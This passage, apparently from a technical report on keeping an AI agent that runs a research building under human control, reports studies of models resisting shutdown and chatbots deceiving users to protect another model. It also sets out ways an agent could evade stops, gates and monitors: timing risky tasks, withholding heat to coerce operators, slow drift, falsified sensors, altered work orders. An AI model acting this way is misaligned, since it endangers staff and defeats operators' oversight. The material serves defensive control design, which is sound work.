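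### How far the shutdown evidence goes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds the experimental evidence on shutdown too weak to support fears that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which continuing did no significant harm. Most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from Grok 4, and DeepMind's prompts eliminated resistance in the models it tested. Palisade's robot dog experiment adds a second task, but Palisade also ran the maths experiment.

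Thorstad also responds to a mathematical argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by continuing will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad objects that a request to stop gives the agent new evidence that continuing might be harmful, and that an agent that cares about human wishes would take the request into account. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would like to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to.

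The AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. Their result assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of goals that fits its training. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible because models apply what they have learned to similar cases. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

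These objections are less reassuring about coercion in a building. Thorstad points out that a global catastrophe would interfere with many of the goals an agent might have, which gives it a reason to accept a shutdown that would prevent one. A cold laboratory would interfere with very few of those goals, so the agent has less reason to accept a shutdown. An agent that is withholding heat to get its way also already knows that the operators object.

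Changing an agent's goals can also make it less useful. Thorstad discusses agents that researchers trained to be indifferent to how long they run. In a simple game, such an agent would often pass up a button that gave it more time to collect coins. Cutting the motor's power with a relay avoids this problem because it doesn't require changing the agent.

### Promises to accept a stop

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, models must let people shut them down and must give up on a task if they could finish it only by getting around the rules. The draft puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing the task.

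Microsoft's draft code addresses the conflict in the shutdown experiments, where models had to choose between finishing a task and obeying an order to stop. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by. The company plans to revise the code and use the new version to guide development from 2027.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced AI models to powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He argued that an authorised person should always be able to interrupt a model in the middle of a task. Companies already apply this thinking to people. For example, a bank may trust its cashiers completely and still not give any of them sole access to the vault.

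The code of conduct is meant to make the model behave well, while Nadella argues that the company should keep a working stop. An engineer can check the stop by using it, but can only sample the model's behaviour. Good behaviour is still valuable because, unlike a relay, a cooperative agent can explain which jobs are unfinished.

Operators also should not rely on one agent to switch off another. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model.

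### When cutting the power is dangerous

ISO 13850 requires designers to make the emergency stop safe enough that a person can decide to press it without first considering the consequences. This rule is especially important for limiting an agent's leverage over the operator. If stopping the machine could hurt someone, the operator has to hesitate, and an agent can take advantage of that.

Humanoid robots are the clearest example. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that immediately cutting power to a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives an average height of 163 centimetres and weight of 66 kilograms. If a robot of that weight falls and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, it releases about 500 joules, roughly the energy of a 50-kilogram sack dropped from a metre.

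The robot can instead crouch or sit down before it loses power. But Prather and Keller point out that these extra movements can create new hazards, and that success depends on the robot's posture and the floor as well as on working parts. A failure rate per hour therefore doesn't describe the risk well. In 2025 there were no standard tests for this kind of stop. ISO is preparing a standard for industrial robots that need active balancing. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, and it excludes places open to the public.

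Keeping people away from the robot would help, but the roboticist Melonee Wise told Tech Briefs that a humanoid's main value is in touching things. Designers can at least put the program that makes the robot crouch in a separate controller that the agent can't change, with a timer that cuts the power a few seconds later.

Robots that can't fall over may still drop things. A gripper that uses suction or an electromagnet lets go when the power fails, and a raised arm can sink unless it has a mechanical brake. The EU regulation doesn't allow machines to drop what they are holding, and according to ISO 13850, magnetic clamps may have to stay on during an emergency stop. A gripper closed by a spring is simpler because it holds on without power. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also describes a "normal stop" that keeps hold of the load, partly so that people won't use the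 emergency stop for everyday pauses.

The research building's fume hoods also need power to stay safe, so one big red button for the whole building would be a mistake.

An agent that can plan could deliberately time its work so that stopping it would cause harm. It could have the robot carry acid whenever the operators seemed likely to intervene, or start a sterilizer cycle just before a meeting about replacing the agent. Each action would look like ordinary work. The operators can limit this tactic by deciding in advance how every task may end and forbidding tasks that have no acceptable ending.

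### An exit plan for the research building

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, calls for approved exits, which are states that people choose in advance for equipment to enter when an autonomous system loses its authority. The article also distinguishes loss of authority from a fault or a hazard. For example, a boiler can keep running safely without the agent if the operators have merely stopped trusting the agent, but it has to shut down if the pressure is too high, no matter who is in charge.

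The research building's plan needs a separate response for each case.

| Equipment | Operators withdraw the agent's authority | Immediate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler | Local controller holds 6 bar | Spring closes the gas valve |
| Fume hoods | Fans run at full speed | Fans keep running while staff close the hoods and leave |
| Doors | Locks follow a fixed timetable | Inside handles open the doors, and the fire alarm panel releases the escape routes |
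| Robot | Brakes, keeps its grip and waits for a person | Button cuts the motor power, and springs hold the arm and gripper |

Suppose that by ten one morning the agent has slowed the fans, raised the boiler to 7 bar and scheduled the laboratory doors to lock at noon. Its robot is carrying a sealed bottle of acid through a fire door. To take over, the facilities engineer turns a key in the control room, which opens a relay and physically disconnects the agent's computer from the building's network.

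If someone only disconnected the agent, the equipment would keep following the agent's last commands, so the fans would stay slow and the doors would still lock at noon. The local controllers therefore have to delete the agent's schedules and replace its settings with fallback values that only a person at each controller can change. In this plan, they do so after ten seconds without a signal from the agent's connection, which also covers a cut cable or a crashed computer. The EU regulation similarly requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if it doesn't receive a validation signal in time.

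By 10:01, the fans are at full speed and the noon lock command is gone. The boiler drops to 6 bar, which is enough for the sterilizers to finish their cycle. The robot has stopped in the fire door, holding the bottle. Stopping there is acceptable only if someone can move the robot quickly, so the plan includes a lever to release its wheel brakes and lists the two people on each floor who know how to use it.

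The agent plays no part in stopping the machine or handing over control. Even though it knows the most about what is happening, it shouldn't decide when handing over is safest, because an agent that didn't want to stop could always find a reason to wait, such as a delicate experiment or a full fume hood. If a task does need time to finish safely, the plan should set a fixed limit and leave the timing to a local controller.

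Some of the ways to stop a task safely may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the positions that valves take when they lose power, and two industrial standards, PackML and ISA-88, that define operating states for packaging machines and batch processes. Engineers still need to check that these cover every task the agent can perform, because they may not have been designed for the agent suddenly losing authority.

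### Withdrawing authority at random moments

A plan that works when the robot is parked may fail when it is halfway through a door. Gill-Lakhowal therefore recommends withdrawing the agent's authority at random points and checking whether the equipment follows the approved plan. Random timing also makes it harder for the agent to prepare. If the operators always tested on the first Monday of the month, the agent could make sure the robot was empty and the fans were running fast at that time.

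The operators can pick the test times by rolling dice and write them on paper, since the agent reads the calendar and email. During the test, they should use water instead of acid and have someone near each hood. The chemists can know the week of the test without knowing the minute.

Rare situations need many tests. If the robot spends 2% of its working time in a fire door, the chance that at least one of *n* random tests catches it there is:

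1 − 0.98ⁿ

This gives 64% for 50 tests and 95% for 150. Fifty tests take about a year at one a week, so the operators should also deliberately test the worst situations they can think of. Random tests are best at finding situations they haven't thought of.

Each test should record how long the withdrawal took to reach the actuator. If the engineer turned the key at 10:00:00 and the fans began to speed up at 10:00:12, the delay was 12 seconds, 2 seconds longer than the controllers' limit. Gill-Lakhowal would also document who approved the exit and what authority the agent had throughout the action.

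After withdrawing the agent's access, the operators should look for harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. If the temperature setting on the top floor moves from 18°C to 20°C a minute later, nobody is at risk, but no one should have been able to change it remotely. The agent may have a second route into the building's controls, perhaps through a forgotten account.

This kind of test has an advantage over the simulated shutdowns in the experiments, where a model may behave better if it suspects a test. Here, the model's suspicions can't affect a relay that has already opened. The model could still prepare beforehand, for example by sending a technician a work order to rewire the fans.

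### Running the building without the agent

Stopping the agent is of little use if the operators have to reconnect it an hour later to get the heating back. The staff must therefore be able to start running each service by hand before the outage does serious harm.

They can estimate that time for the heating. A building without heat cools towards the outside temperature roughly according to:

inside temperature = outside + (starting temperature − outside) × e^(−t/τ)

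Here *t* is the time since the heat went off, and τ describes how slowly the building loses heat. With a τ of 30 hours and an outside temperature of −10°C, the laboratories fall from 20°C to 12°C in about 9 hours. After about 21 hours they reach 5°C, and pipes in cold corners are in danger of freezing.

But the exit plan runs the fume-hood fans at full speed, which draws cold air into the building. If that lowers τ to 6 hours, the laboratories reach 12°C in less than 2 hours. The operators could easily miss this if they planned each service separately. They could slow the cooling by closing unused hoods and turning down their fans with a local switch, as long as a person checks every hood first.

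The table gives a plausible time limit for each service, assuming that its exit also fails.

| Service | How staff run it by hand | Longest safe interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Fume hoods | Switch beside each fan, with a backup power supply | None while someone is using a hood |
| Leaving a room | Inside handle | None |
| Entering a room | Mechanical keys in the control room | 10 minutes |
| Heating | Thermostats on the walls and hand-operated valves on the heating pipes | 2 hours in freezing weather |
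| Deliveries by the robot | Staff with a trolley | 4 hours |
| Steam for the sterilizers | Trained technician at the boiler's own panel | 1 day, with a stock of sterile equipment |

A wall thermostat is a local control only if it opens the valve through its own wiring, rather than sending its reading to the building management system and waiting for a response. The keys must be in a cabinet with an ordinary lock, and one of them must open the boiler room. This equipment is useful even if the agent never misbehaves, because intruders have locked owners out of their own building systems.

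Staff also lose skills they don't use, so the operators could run the building without the agent for half a day every three months, at least once in winter and once with only the night shift. One engineer working alone might need 20 minutes to check the hoods, 10 to hand out keys and 90 to get the heating going. That adds up to 2 hours, which leaves no time for a stuck valve. The engineer would also miss the 10-minute limit for entry by checking the hoods first, so a second person has to hand out the keys during the check.

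The drill may show that only one technician can balance the heating by hand, and that the technician is on holiday for two weeks in January. The operators should then train somebody else or call in a contractor for those weeks. Otherwise nobody could run the heating without the agent while the technician is away, and the operators would have a good reason not to turn the key that disconnects it.

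## Limiting the commands an agent can give

The key that disconnects the agent helps only after someone notices a problem. A command gate, which is a program outside the agent, can act earlier. It checks each action the agent requests, then passes, alters or refuses it before any equipment moves. The independent interlocks stay in place beneath it in case the gate makes an error.

### How a gate checks a request

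Suppose laboratory 3.12 is at 20°C on a January afternoon, and the agent decides to cool it to 12°C until the next morning. It has to send the gate a typed request with fields for the action, room, temperature and end time, each of which accepts only one kind of value. The agent can attach an explanation for the operators to read later, but the gate doesn't use it, so the agent can't use it to get around a rule.

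| Check | Rule in the research building | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The action and the room are on the gate's list | Passes |
| Permission | The agent may set temperatures in laboratories, but not in the control room | Passes |
| Range | 12 to 24°C | Passes |
| Rate | No more than 2°C lower in an hour | Fails |
| Plant state | At least 18°C while someone is in the room | Fails, because a motion sensor has detected a chemist |

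The gate could refuse this request or change the 12 to 18, which satisfies every rule. Altering a request makes sense when a smaller amount is still useful, as with a robot's speed. But if the agent asks for 70 bar of steam, something has clearly gone wrong, and the gate should refuse rather than substitute the highest permitted pressure. A door lock has no middle setting, so the gate can only pass or refuse a request to change it.

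The gate must also be the agent's only route to the equipment. The building management system should therefore accept commands from the gate's account and give the agent no account of its own.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a gate like this for a simulated acetone plant. The agent can give five kinds of command, including changing a target within a fixed range, starting a spare pump and doing nothing. It can't move a valve directly or change the limit at which an interlock acts. When the gate refuses a proposal, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can revise the proposal, making up to four in all. The reasons help a mistaken agent correct itself, but they also help a hostile one find the limits. The research building's gate could give a reason for the first refusal and alert the operators if the agent keeps trying.

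### Handing over to a simpler controller

Refusing a command leaves the equipment as it was, which may not be safe. If the heating is already off and the laboratories are getting colder, the gate can't warm them by refusing further commands.

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor lets the complex controller run the equipment only while the simple one could still bring it back to safety. Engineers call this set of conditions the recoverable region, and the simple controller has to take over before the equipment leaves it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) credits Simplex with pioneering the idea that a well-verified controller can override a more capable one.

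For the heating, the simple controller could be a wall thermostat that turns the radiators fully on. Suppose the laboratories must stay above 16°C, the radiators take half an hour to get hot, and it is −10°C outside. The cooling formula used earlier for the exit plan gives the temperature at which the thermostat has to take over:

takeover temperature = −10 + (16 + 10) × e^(0.5/τ)

The takeover temperature is 16.4°C when the fume-hood fans are running slowly (τ = 30 hours) and 18.3°C when they are at full speed (τ = 6 hours). A monitor that only measured room temperature and acted at 16.4°C would therefore act too late whenever the fans were running fast. If the boiler isn't powerful enough to heat the building with every fan at full speed, no takeover temperature works.

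An agent that can plan could exploit this by speeding up the fans and letting the boiler go cold before lowering the heating. Each command might be within the agent's permissions, but together they would shrink the recoverable region. The monitor must therefore account for the fans and the boiler, and the thermostat must be able to start the boiler. A person should decide when the agent gets control back. Otherwise the agent could cool the rooms again as soon as the thermostat had warmed them.

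### Cooling Google's data centres

An early industrial system combined a command gate with this kind of fallback. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how DeepMind and Google let AI control the cooling in several data centres. An earlier version, in use since 2016, had only recommended settings, but the operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out.

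Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system discarded any action in which it had low confidence. It then chose the most efficient action that satisfied a list of constraints written by the operators. Before carrying out the action, the data centre's local control system checked it against a second set of constraints. If the AI violated a constraint, the cooling automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time.

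The AI improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. DeepMind had kept it within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Dam reported that AI was still directing cooling in data centres in June 2026.

These savings show that AI can be useful behind a gate. They are weaker evidence that a gate can stop a hostile agent, because Gamble and Gao don't report how often the checks refused an action. The system also had a much narrower job than an agent that reads staff email and sends messages.

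Falling back on a conventional controller may not hurt performance much either. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids. After a disturbance, the model's errors were about ten times as large as those of a conventional predictive controller, but the model was nearly three times better at bringing the column to its targets from unusual starting conditions. Operators could therefore use an agent for large changes and leave steady running to the conventional controller.

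### A speed limit that depends on distance

A robot near a person needs a correction within a fraction of a second, whereas a thermostat can take half an hour to restore the heat. One way to calculate the correction is with a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the situation is safe and falls to zero at the limit of safety.

Suppose the research building's robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people. If *d* is its distance from a person in metres, the barrier function is:

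h = d − 0.5

The robot may approach, but *h* has to shrink more slowly as it gets closer to zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The constant γ is called the gain. If the person stands still and the robot drives straight towards them at speed *v*, then *h* shrinks at exactly that speed. With a gain of 1 per second, the rule becomes:

v ≤ d − 0.5

The robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, but at only 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres. The filter changes only commands that exceed the limit. At 1 metre, where the limit is 0.5 metres per second, it passes a request for 0.3 unchanged and reduces a request for 0.8 to 0.5.

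Even an agent that always requests top speed can't reach the person. If the starting distance is 2 metres, the distance after *t* seconds is 0.5 + 1.5 × e^(−t) metres, which is 1.05 metres after one second and 0.57 metres after three. The distance keeps getting closer to 0.5 metres without reaching it.

The gain must be low enough for the robot's brakes to keep it within the speed limit. Following the limit from 1.5 metres per second requires a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. A robot that can stop from 1 metre per second within 20 centimetres can decelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared. Doubling the gain would let the robot travel at 1.5 metres per second when it was 1.25 metres away, but would require a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, which is more than its brakes can provide.

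The rule fails if the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, because the gap then closes at *v* + 1 metres per second. If they start 2 metres apart, the robot would be within 0.5 metres of the person after 0.92 seconds, even though it never exceeded its speed limit. It would have slowed to a stop by then, but the person would walk into it half a second later.

The filter can allow for this by subtracting the person's speed from the limit. A negative number in the table means the robot has to back away.

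| Distance | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person approaches at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | −0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | −0.9 m/s |

If a closed door is behind the robot, or it can't reverse that fast, no command satisfies the rule and the guarantee is lost. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that these guarantees weaken when assumptions about the environment are wrong. A designer could assume that everyone is always walking towards the robot, but the robot would then have to stop 1.5 metres away, too far to hand anyone a sample.

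The filter also allows the robot to stand still, so an agent could park it in a doorway, 0.6 metres from a chemist who wants to leave, without breaking the rule.

### Trials in process plants and laboratories

Some designs give the language model less direct control over the equipment. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026), the model only observes the plant and proposes actions, while fixed programs verify the proposals and carry them out.

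The verifier uses the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, an engineering drawing of how the vessels, valves and sensors connect. It checks that the device in a proposal exists, that a command can move it, and that the action is consistent with the device's fail state, the position it takes when it fails. It also traces the action's effects on equipment downstream. A separate list contains the forbidden actions for each scenario.

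Schall tested the design on five simulated scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant for control researchers. In a 50-run study, models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, and the verifier caught every proposal that was structurally invalid or on the forbidden list. It also caught every fault it was meant to cover in 43 proposals that Schall wrote to test it.

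A fixed program should catch everything on its own list, so the verifier's perfect score mainly shows that the program works. It doesn't show how many harmful actions the list omits. The rate of unsafe proposals is more informative because it shows how much the plant would depend on the verifier.

A study of laboratory robots gives some idea of that gap. Laboratory safety rules, such as not mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, are usually written in ordinary language. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to translate these rules into a typed form that records the substances, the robot actions, the condition to check and the response. An ordinary program then turns each rule into a monitor, which compares the robot's next action with the contents, volume and temperature of each container. The language model is not used while the robot is working.

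The team made 812 training examples by rewording 203 rules. In simulated tasks with rules from unfamiliar sources, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of episodes when the trained model translated the rules, compared with 39.5% when an untrained version did. The robot had monitors in both cases, so this difference measures the quality of the translation, not the benefit of having a gate. In a separate test on 14 tasks, the monitors changed fewer than 0.5% of the robot's steps without reducing its success rate.

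Yang and colleagues also replayed 70 dangerous situations and 30 harmless ones.

| Source of the rules | Dangerous situations caught, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| No safety rules | 7 |
| Simple text patterns | 34 |
| Trained language model | 41 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 |

With the trained model, the monitors missed 29 dangerous situations. Better translation could have caught 13 of them. Catching the other 16 would first require adding kinds of rule that the system didn't have, such as one that tracks the heat a chemical reaction gives off. Even the correct translations stopped 4 of the 30 harmless actions, so a longer list of rules could make the robot less useful.

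### Harmful sequences of permitted commands

An agent can also cause harm through a series of commands that each pass the gate. Rosenthal's distillation experiment shows how this can happen without bad intent. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed new targets every five minutes. The gate copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checked nine safety limits. If the copy broke a limit, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted.

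Under one disturbance, the model abandoned its original targets in 6 of 10 runs without the gate. As the column drifted, the model adopted the column's current condition as the new target, then did so again five minutes later. Each target was close to the column's state at the time, so the next half hour looked safe. When Rosenthal added the gate, it allowed the early steps and started blocking only when the drift approached a limit.

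The gate limited the drift, reducing the largest accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.77, but couldn't undo the drift that remained. The last accepted target had already drifted with the column. When the model eventually proposed returning to the original target, the gate rejected this because the sudden change would have required an impossible flow.

A one-line change to the prompt eliminated the drift in all ten runs. This is a good remedy for an agent that has misunderstood its task, but an agent that meant to cause the drift could ignore the instruction. In the research building, an agent could lower a laboratory's temperature by half a degree a day, from 20°C to 12°C in 16 days. A fixed value chosen by the operators, such as 20°C, would be a better fallback for the gate than the last accepted setting.

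Rosenthal's gate also intervened when it didn't need to. Of its 590 interventions in 250 runs, 534 occurred because the normal purity target was exactly on a safety limit, so any overshoot counted as a violation. In one set of operating conditions, the gate refused the first command in all 50 runs, so the agent could never start. If the sterilizers need 7 bar, the gate's limit should therefore be somewhat higher than 7. Operators who see hundreds of pointless refusals may be tempted to switch the gate off.

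Monitoring an action after it has started can catch some problems the gate misses. Qin and colleagues tested a system that checks a robot's actions in advance, watches them as they happen, and can interrupt them or return the robot to an earlier state. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It also detected 61.3% of the problems that developed after the advance check, while other systems that were equally good at checking in advance detected none. The robot still continued unsafely in 22.2% of the trials where conditions changed during the action.

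### False readings and changing conditions

The gate's check on plant state depends on accurate sensors. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a pressure sensor on the reactor reads 1.2 bar too low. The ordinary controller tries to keep the reading at 3.0 bar, so it would let the real pressure rise to about 4.2 bar. The first pressure interlock acts at 4.0 bar, but the gate would detect no problem because both the target and the reading look normal. The simulated interlocks always receive the true pressure, whereas a real interlock would need its own sensor to come close to that.

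Comparing sensors can expose a false reading. A statistical monitor in the same simulation detected the faulty pressure sensor within a minute because the sensor's readings no longer fitted those from the rest of the plant. The monitor took 8.5 minutes to detect a vent valve that was failing gradually, so an agent that falsified readings might go undetected for longer by changing them slowly.

The research building's agent might not need to falsify a sensor. If the gate used room bookings to determine whether a laboratory was occupied, the agent could cancel a booking and then turn down the heat. A motion sensor wired directly to the gate would be harder to manipulate, although it might miss a chemist sitting still at a microscope.

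A correct reading can also become out of date. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover what the user wants, whether the surroundings are suitable and whether the robot is moving safely, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. A check before the robot leaves can confirm that the plan includes the water. Detecting that one room is closed for a medical procedure requires current information about the building, and the robot's speed has to be checked while it is moving.

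They accept that one component could contain all three checks, so the argument is about when the checks run, not how many programs run them. In the research building, the gate has to keep checking a request after approving it, because a laboratory that was empty when the agent turned down the heating at two may have a chemist in it at three.

Bensalem and colleagues also show how to combine the reliability of separate checks. If each of three checks works in 99% of cases, all three work in at least 97% of cases. That figure would be too optimistic for an agent that looked for cases where a check fails.

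### Fixed rules or a second model

A second language model could review each command and might detect a danger that nobody had listed, such as a command to lock a laboratory just as visitors are due to arrive.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared this approach with fixed rules in 20 scenarios where equipment or sensors failed. The fixed rules required the agent to cite trusted readings, identify the hazard, follow the operating procedure and stay within its authority. The second model was a copy of the agent's model, with written criteria for approving a command. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows how often the plant stopped with an agent. The rows are not comparable with each other because the two agents made decisions on different schedules.

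| Agent's model | No further check | Second model | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 |

With GPT-5 nano, the second model approved some commands that led to a stop and rejected others that might have prevented one. Simulating each command 30 minutes ahead resulted in 5 stops, the same number as the fixed rules, but the simulation was a perfect copy of the plant, which no real building has. Using the simulation and the fixed rules together resulted in 6 stops. In four of the 20 scenarios, the researchers found no single command that would have kept the plant running.

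These results favour fixed rules, but not conclusively. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the difference between 9 and 11 stops could be chance. Both models are small, and a leading model of late 2026 might be a much better judge. The number of stops mainly measures lost production, and none of the scenarios involved an agent that was trying to cause harm.

A more capable judge could still sympathise with the agent or fall for a planted instruction. The research building could still use a second model that could only object to commands. The model could send a suspicious command to the operators, but not approve one that the fixed rules had refused. It also shouldn't be able to delay urgent protective commands, such as speeding up a fume-hood fan.

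### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation will soon require a limit of this kind for machines with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

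The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A correction published in July 2023 moved the date from 14 January. A 2024 amendment on emergencies in the EU's internal market did not change the rule on self-evolving machines.

For the research building's robot, the manufacturer might define the movement space as certain corridors and laboratories, and the task as carrying samples and supplies. It is less clear whether the robot counts as self-evolving if its language model stays the same but keeps notes on past jobs. The rule also wouldn't prevent the robot from stopping in a fire door during a delivery, because it would still be within its task and movement space.

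### Cumulative limits for the research building

The robot in the doorway and the laboratory that cools by half a degree a day show why the gate also needs limits on totals. For heating, it could add up how cold each room has been and for how long:

heat shortfall = (18 − room temperature) × hours, counted while the room is occupied and below 18°C

One hour at 12°C and three hours at 16°C each give a shortfall of 6 degree-hours. Laboratories with temperature-sensitive experiments could count as occupied day and night.

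The table proposes initial limits for the whole building, which the operators should compare with a year of normal records. For example, if last winter's worst ordinary week had a shortfall of 9 degree-hours, a weekly limit of 12 would rarely interfere with normal work.

| What the gate adds up | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heat shortfall in each room | 6 degree-hours a day and 12 a week | Wall thermostat takes over at 20°C |
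| Laboratory doors locked at once in working hours | 2 on each floor | Locks return to their fixed timetable |
| Time a fume-hood fan runs below its daytime speed while staff are in the room | 10 minutes a day, and none with the hood open | Fan runs at full speed |
| Time the robot stands in a doorway | 2 minutes an hour | Alarm calls staff to move it |
| Boiler restarts | 4 a day | Local controller holds 6 bar |

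The gate should measure what happens in the building as well as count commands. An agent can make a laboratory cold by lowering its target temperature, slowing the hot-water pump or not starting the boiler in the morning. In the last case, the agent sends no command for the gate to refuse, but the thermometer still records the low temperature. The counters need their own sensors and must keep their totals if the gate restarts. The agent must not be able to reset the counters.

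The weekly limit of 12 degree-hours is needed because an agent could otherwise use its full daily allowance every day and reach 42 in a week. The agent can still choose when to use its allowance, and might save it for the morning of an important experiment.

The thermostat also has to take over before the total reaches the limit, because a cold room keeps adding to the shortfall while it warms up. Suppose the radiators need half an hour to get hot and then warm the room by 3°C an hour. A room at 16°C adds about 1.7 degree-hours before it gets back to 18°C. A room at 12°C adds 9 degree-hours, which is more than the day's allowance. The gate should therefore include the expected warm-up time in its total and act while the room is still fairly warm.

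If these limits work, an agent that threatens to freeze the laboratories can't do much more than keep them at 16°C for a few hours. Operators who know this can refuse its demands.

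## Who can change the safety system

The gate's limits and the boiler's pressure switch protect people only while their settings stay as the engineers left them. An agent that could raise the switch's limit from 10 bar to 20, or reset the count of degree-hours, could defeat the protection without finding a gap in it. A safety function is therefore independent of the agent only to the extent that the agent can't get the access people use to program, bypass and maintain it.

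### Six routes to a safety function

Suppose a safety controller runs the research building's fume-hood fans at full speed whenever a hood is open. Even if it has its own sensors, wiring and power supply, there are at least six ways to change what it does.

The most direct way to change the safety system is through the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write and load the controller's program. Anyone who controls that computer can load a different program, perhaps one with a lower fan speed.

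Manufacturers also offer remote support, in which a technician connects from elsewhere to diagnose a fault. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, warns that someone who steals an engineer's login for remote work can reach the same systems as the engineer. The building's agent might not need to steal anything, because it could open a support ticket that describes a fault and suggests a new setting.

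Manufacturers update firmware, the software built into a device, to fix faults. One of the two indictments described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that between 2012 and 2014, intruders broke into suppliers of industrial control software and hid malware in genuine updates, which customers then installed. Confirming that an update comes from the manufacturer may not help if an intruder has already broken into the manufacturer's systems.

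The bypass switch is another route. If it is a button on a screen, the agent's account might be able to press it.

Replacing a part can change a safety function too. If a technician fits a pressure transmitter with a wider range than the old one, a program still set to the old range will underestimate the pressure.

Finally, an agent could change the safety system through the written procedure for approving changes. An agent that drafts work orders could put the wrong limit on a form, and a technician would then set that limit with full approval.

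### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware now known as Triton or Trisis. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex models, were meant to shut the plant down immediately in an emergency, as the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains. Among other things, they protected the plant's burners. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

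Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result. If one disagreed with the other two, the controller took it out of service. This protects against a failing chip, but not against someone who changes the program, because all three processors then run the new version.

A key switch on the front of the controller was supposed to prevent such changes. Engineers could reprogram the controller from a workstation only when the switch was set to "program", a Schneider executive said in Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. Dragos found that someone had left the switch in that position while the plant was running. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* reports that staff had also left the controller cabinets unlocked. In *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, the engineer Mostia (2018) writes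 that the control and safety systems shared engineering workstations.

Gutmanis said the plant's network was secure on paper, but a badly configured buffer zone between the office and control networks let the intruders through. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, said they had been in the company's network since 2014.

The first sign of trouble was a shutdown on a Saturday evening in June. Schneider says the plant removed the controller's processors and sent them to its laboratory in California. Disconnecting them from power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could only check the hardware, and it found no fault. Gutmanis says Schneider wrongly blamed a mechanical failure and should have investigated what had happened in the plant. The intruders had two more months before six controllers shut down in August and investigators discovered the malware.

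The intruders didn't intend either shutdown. Bugs in their malware caused an anomaly, the controllers detected it, and the plant went to a safe state as designed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the intruders wanted the plant to appear normal while it ran unsafely. An owner can't expect a more careful intruder, or a capable agent, to make the same mistake. So if the research building's safety controller shuts down for no clear reason, the engineers should save its memory before cutting the power, and compare its program with a trusted copy.

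The advice that followed was mostly about physical access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on Schneider's instructions to lock the cabinets, remove the keys, and set the operators' screens to show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. It also said the programming computers should never connect to any network except the safety network. The FBI later recommended regular audits of the keys as well. Schneider fixed the vulnerability in a new version in June 2018, but some plants were still using older versions in 2022.

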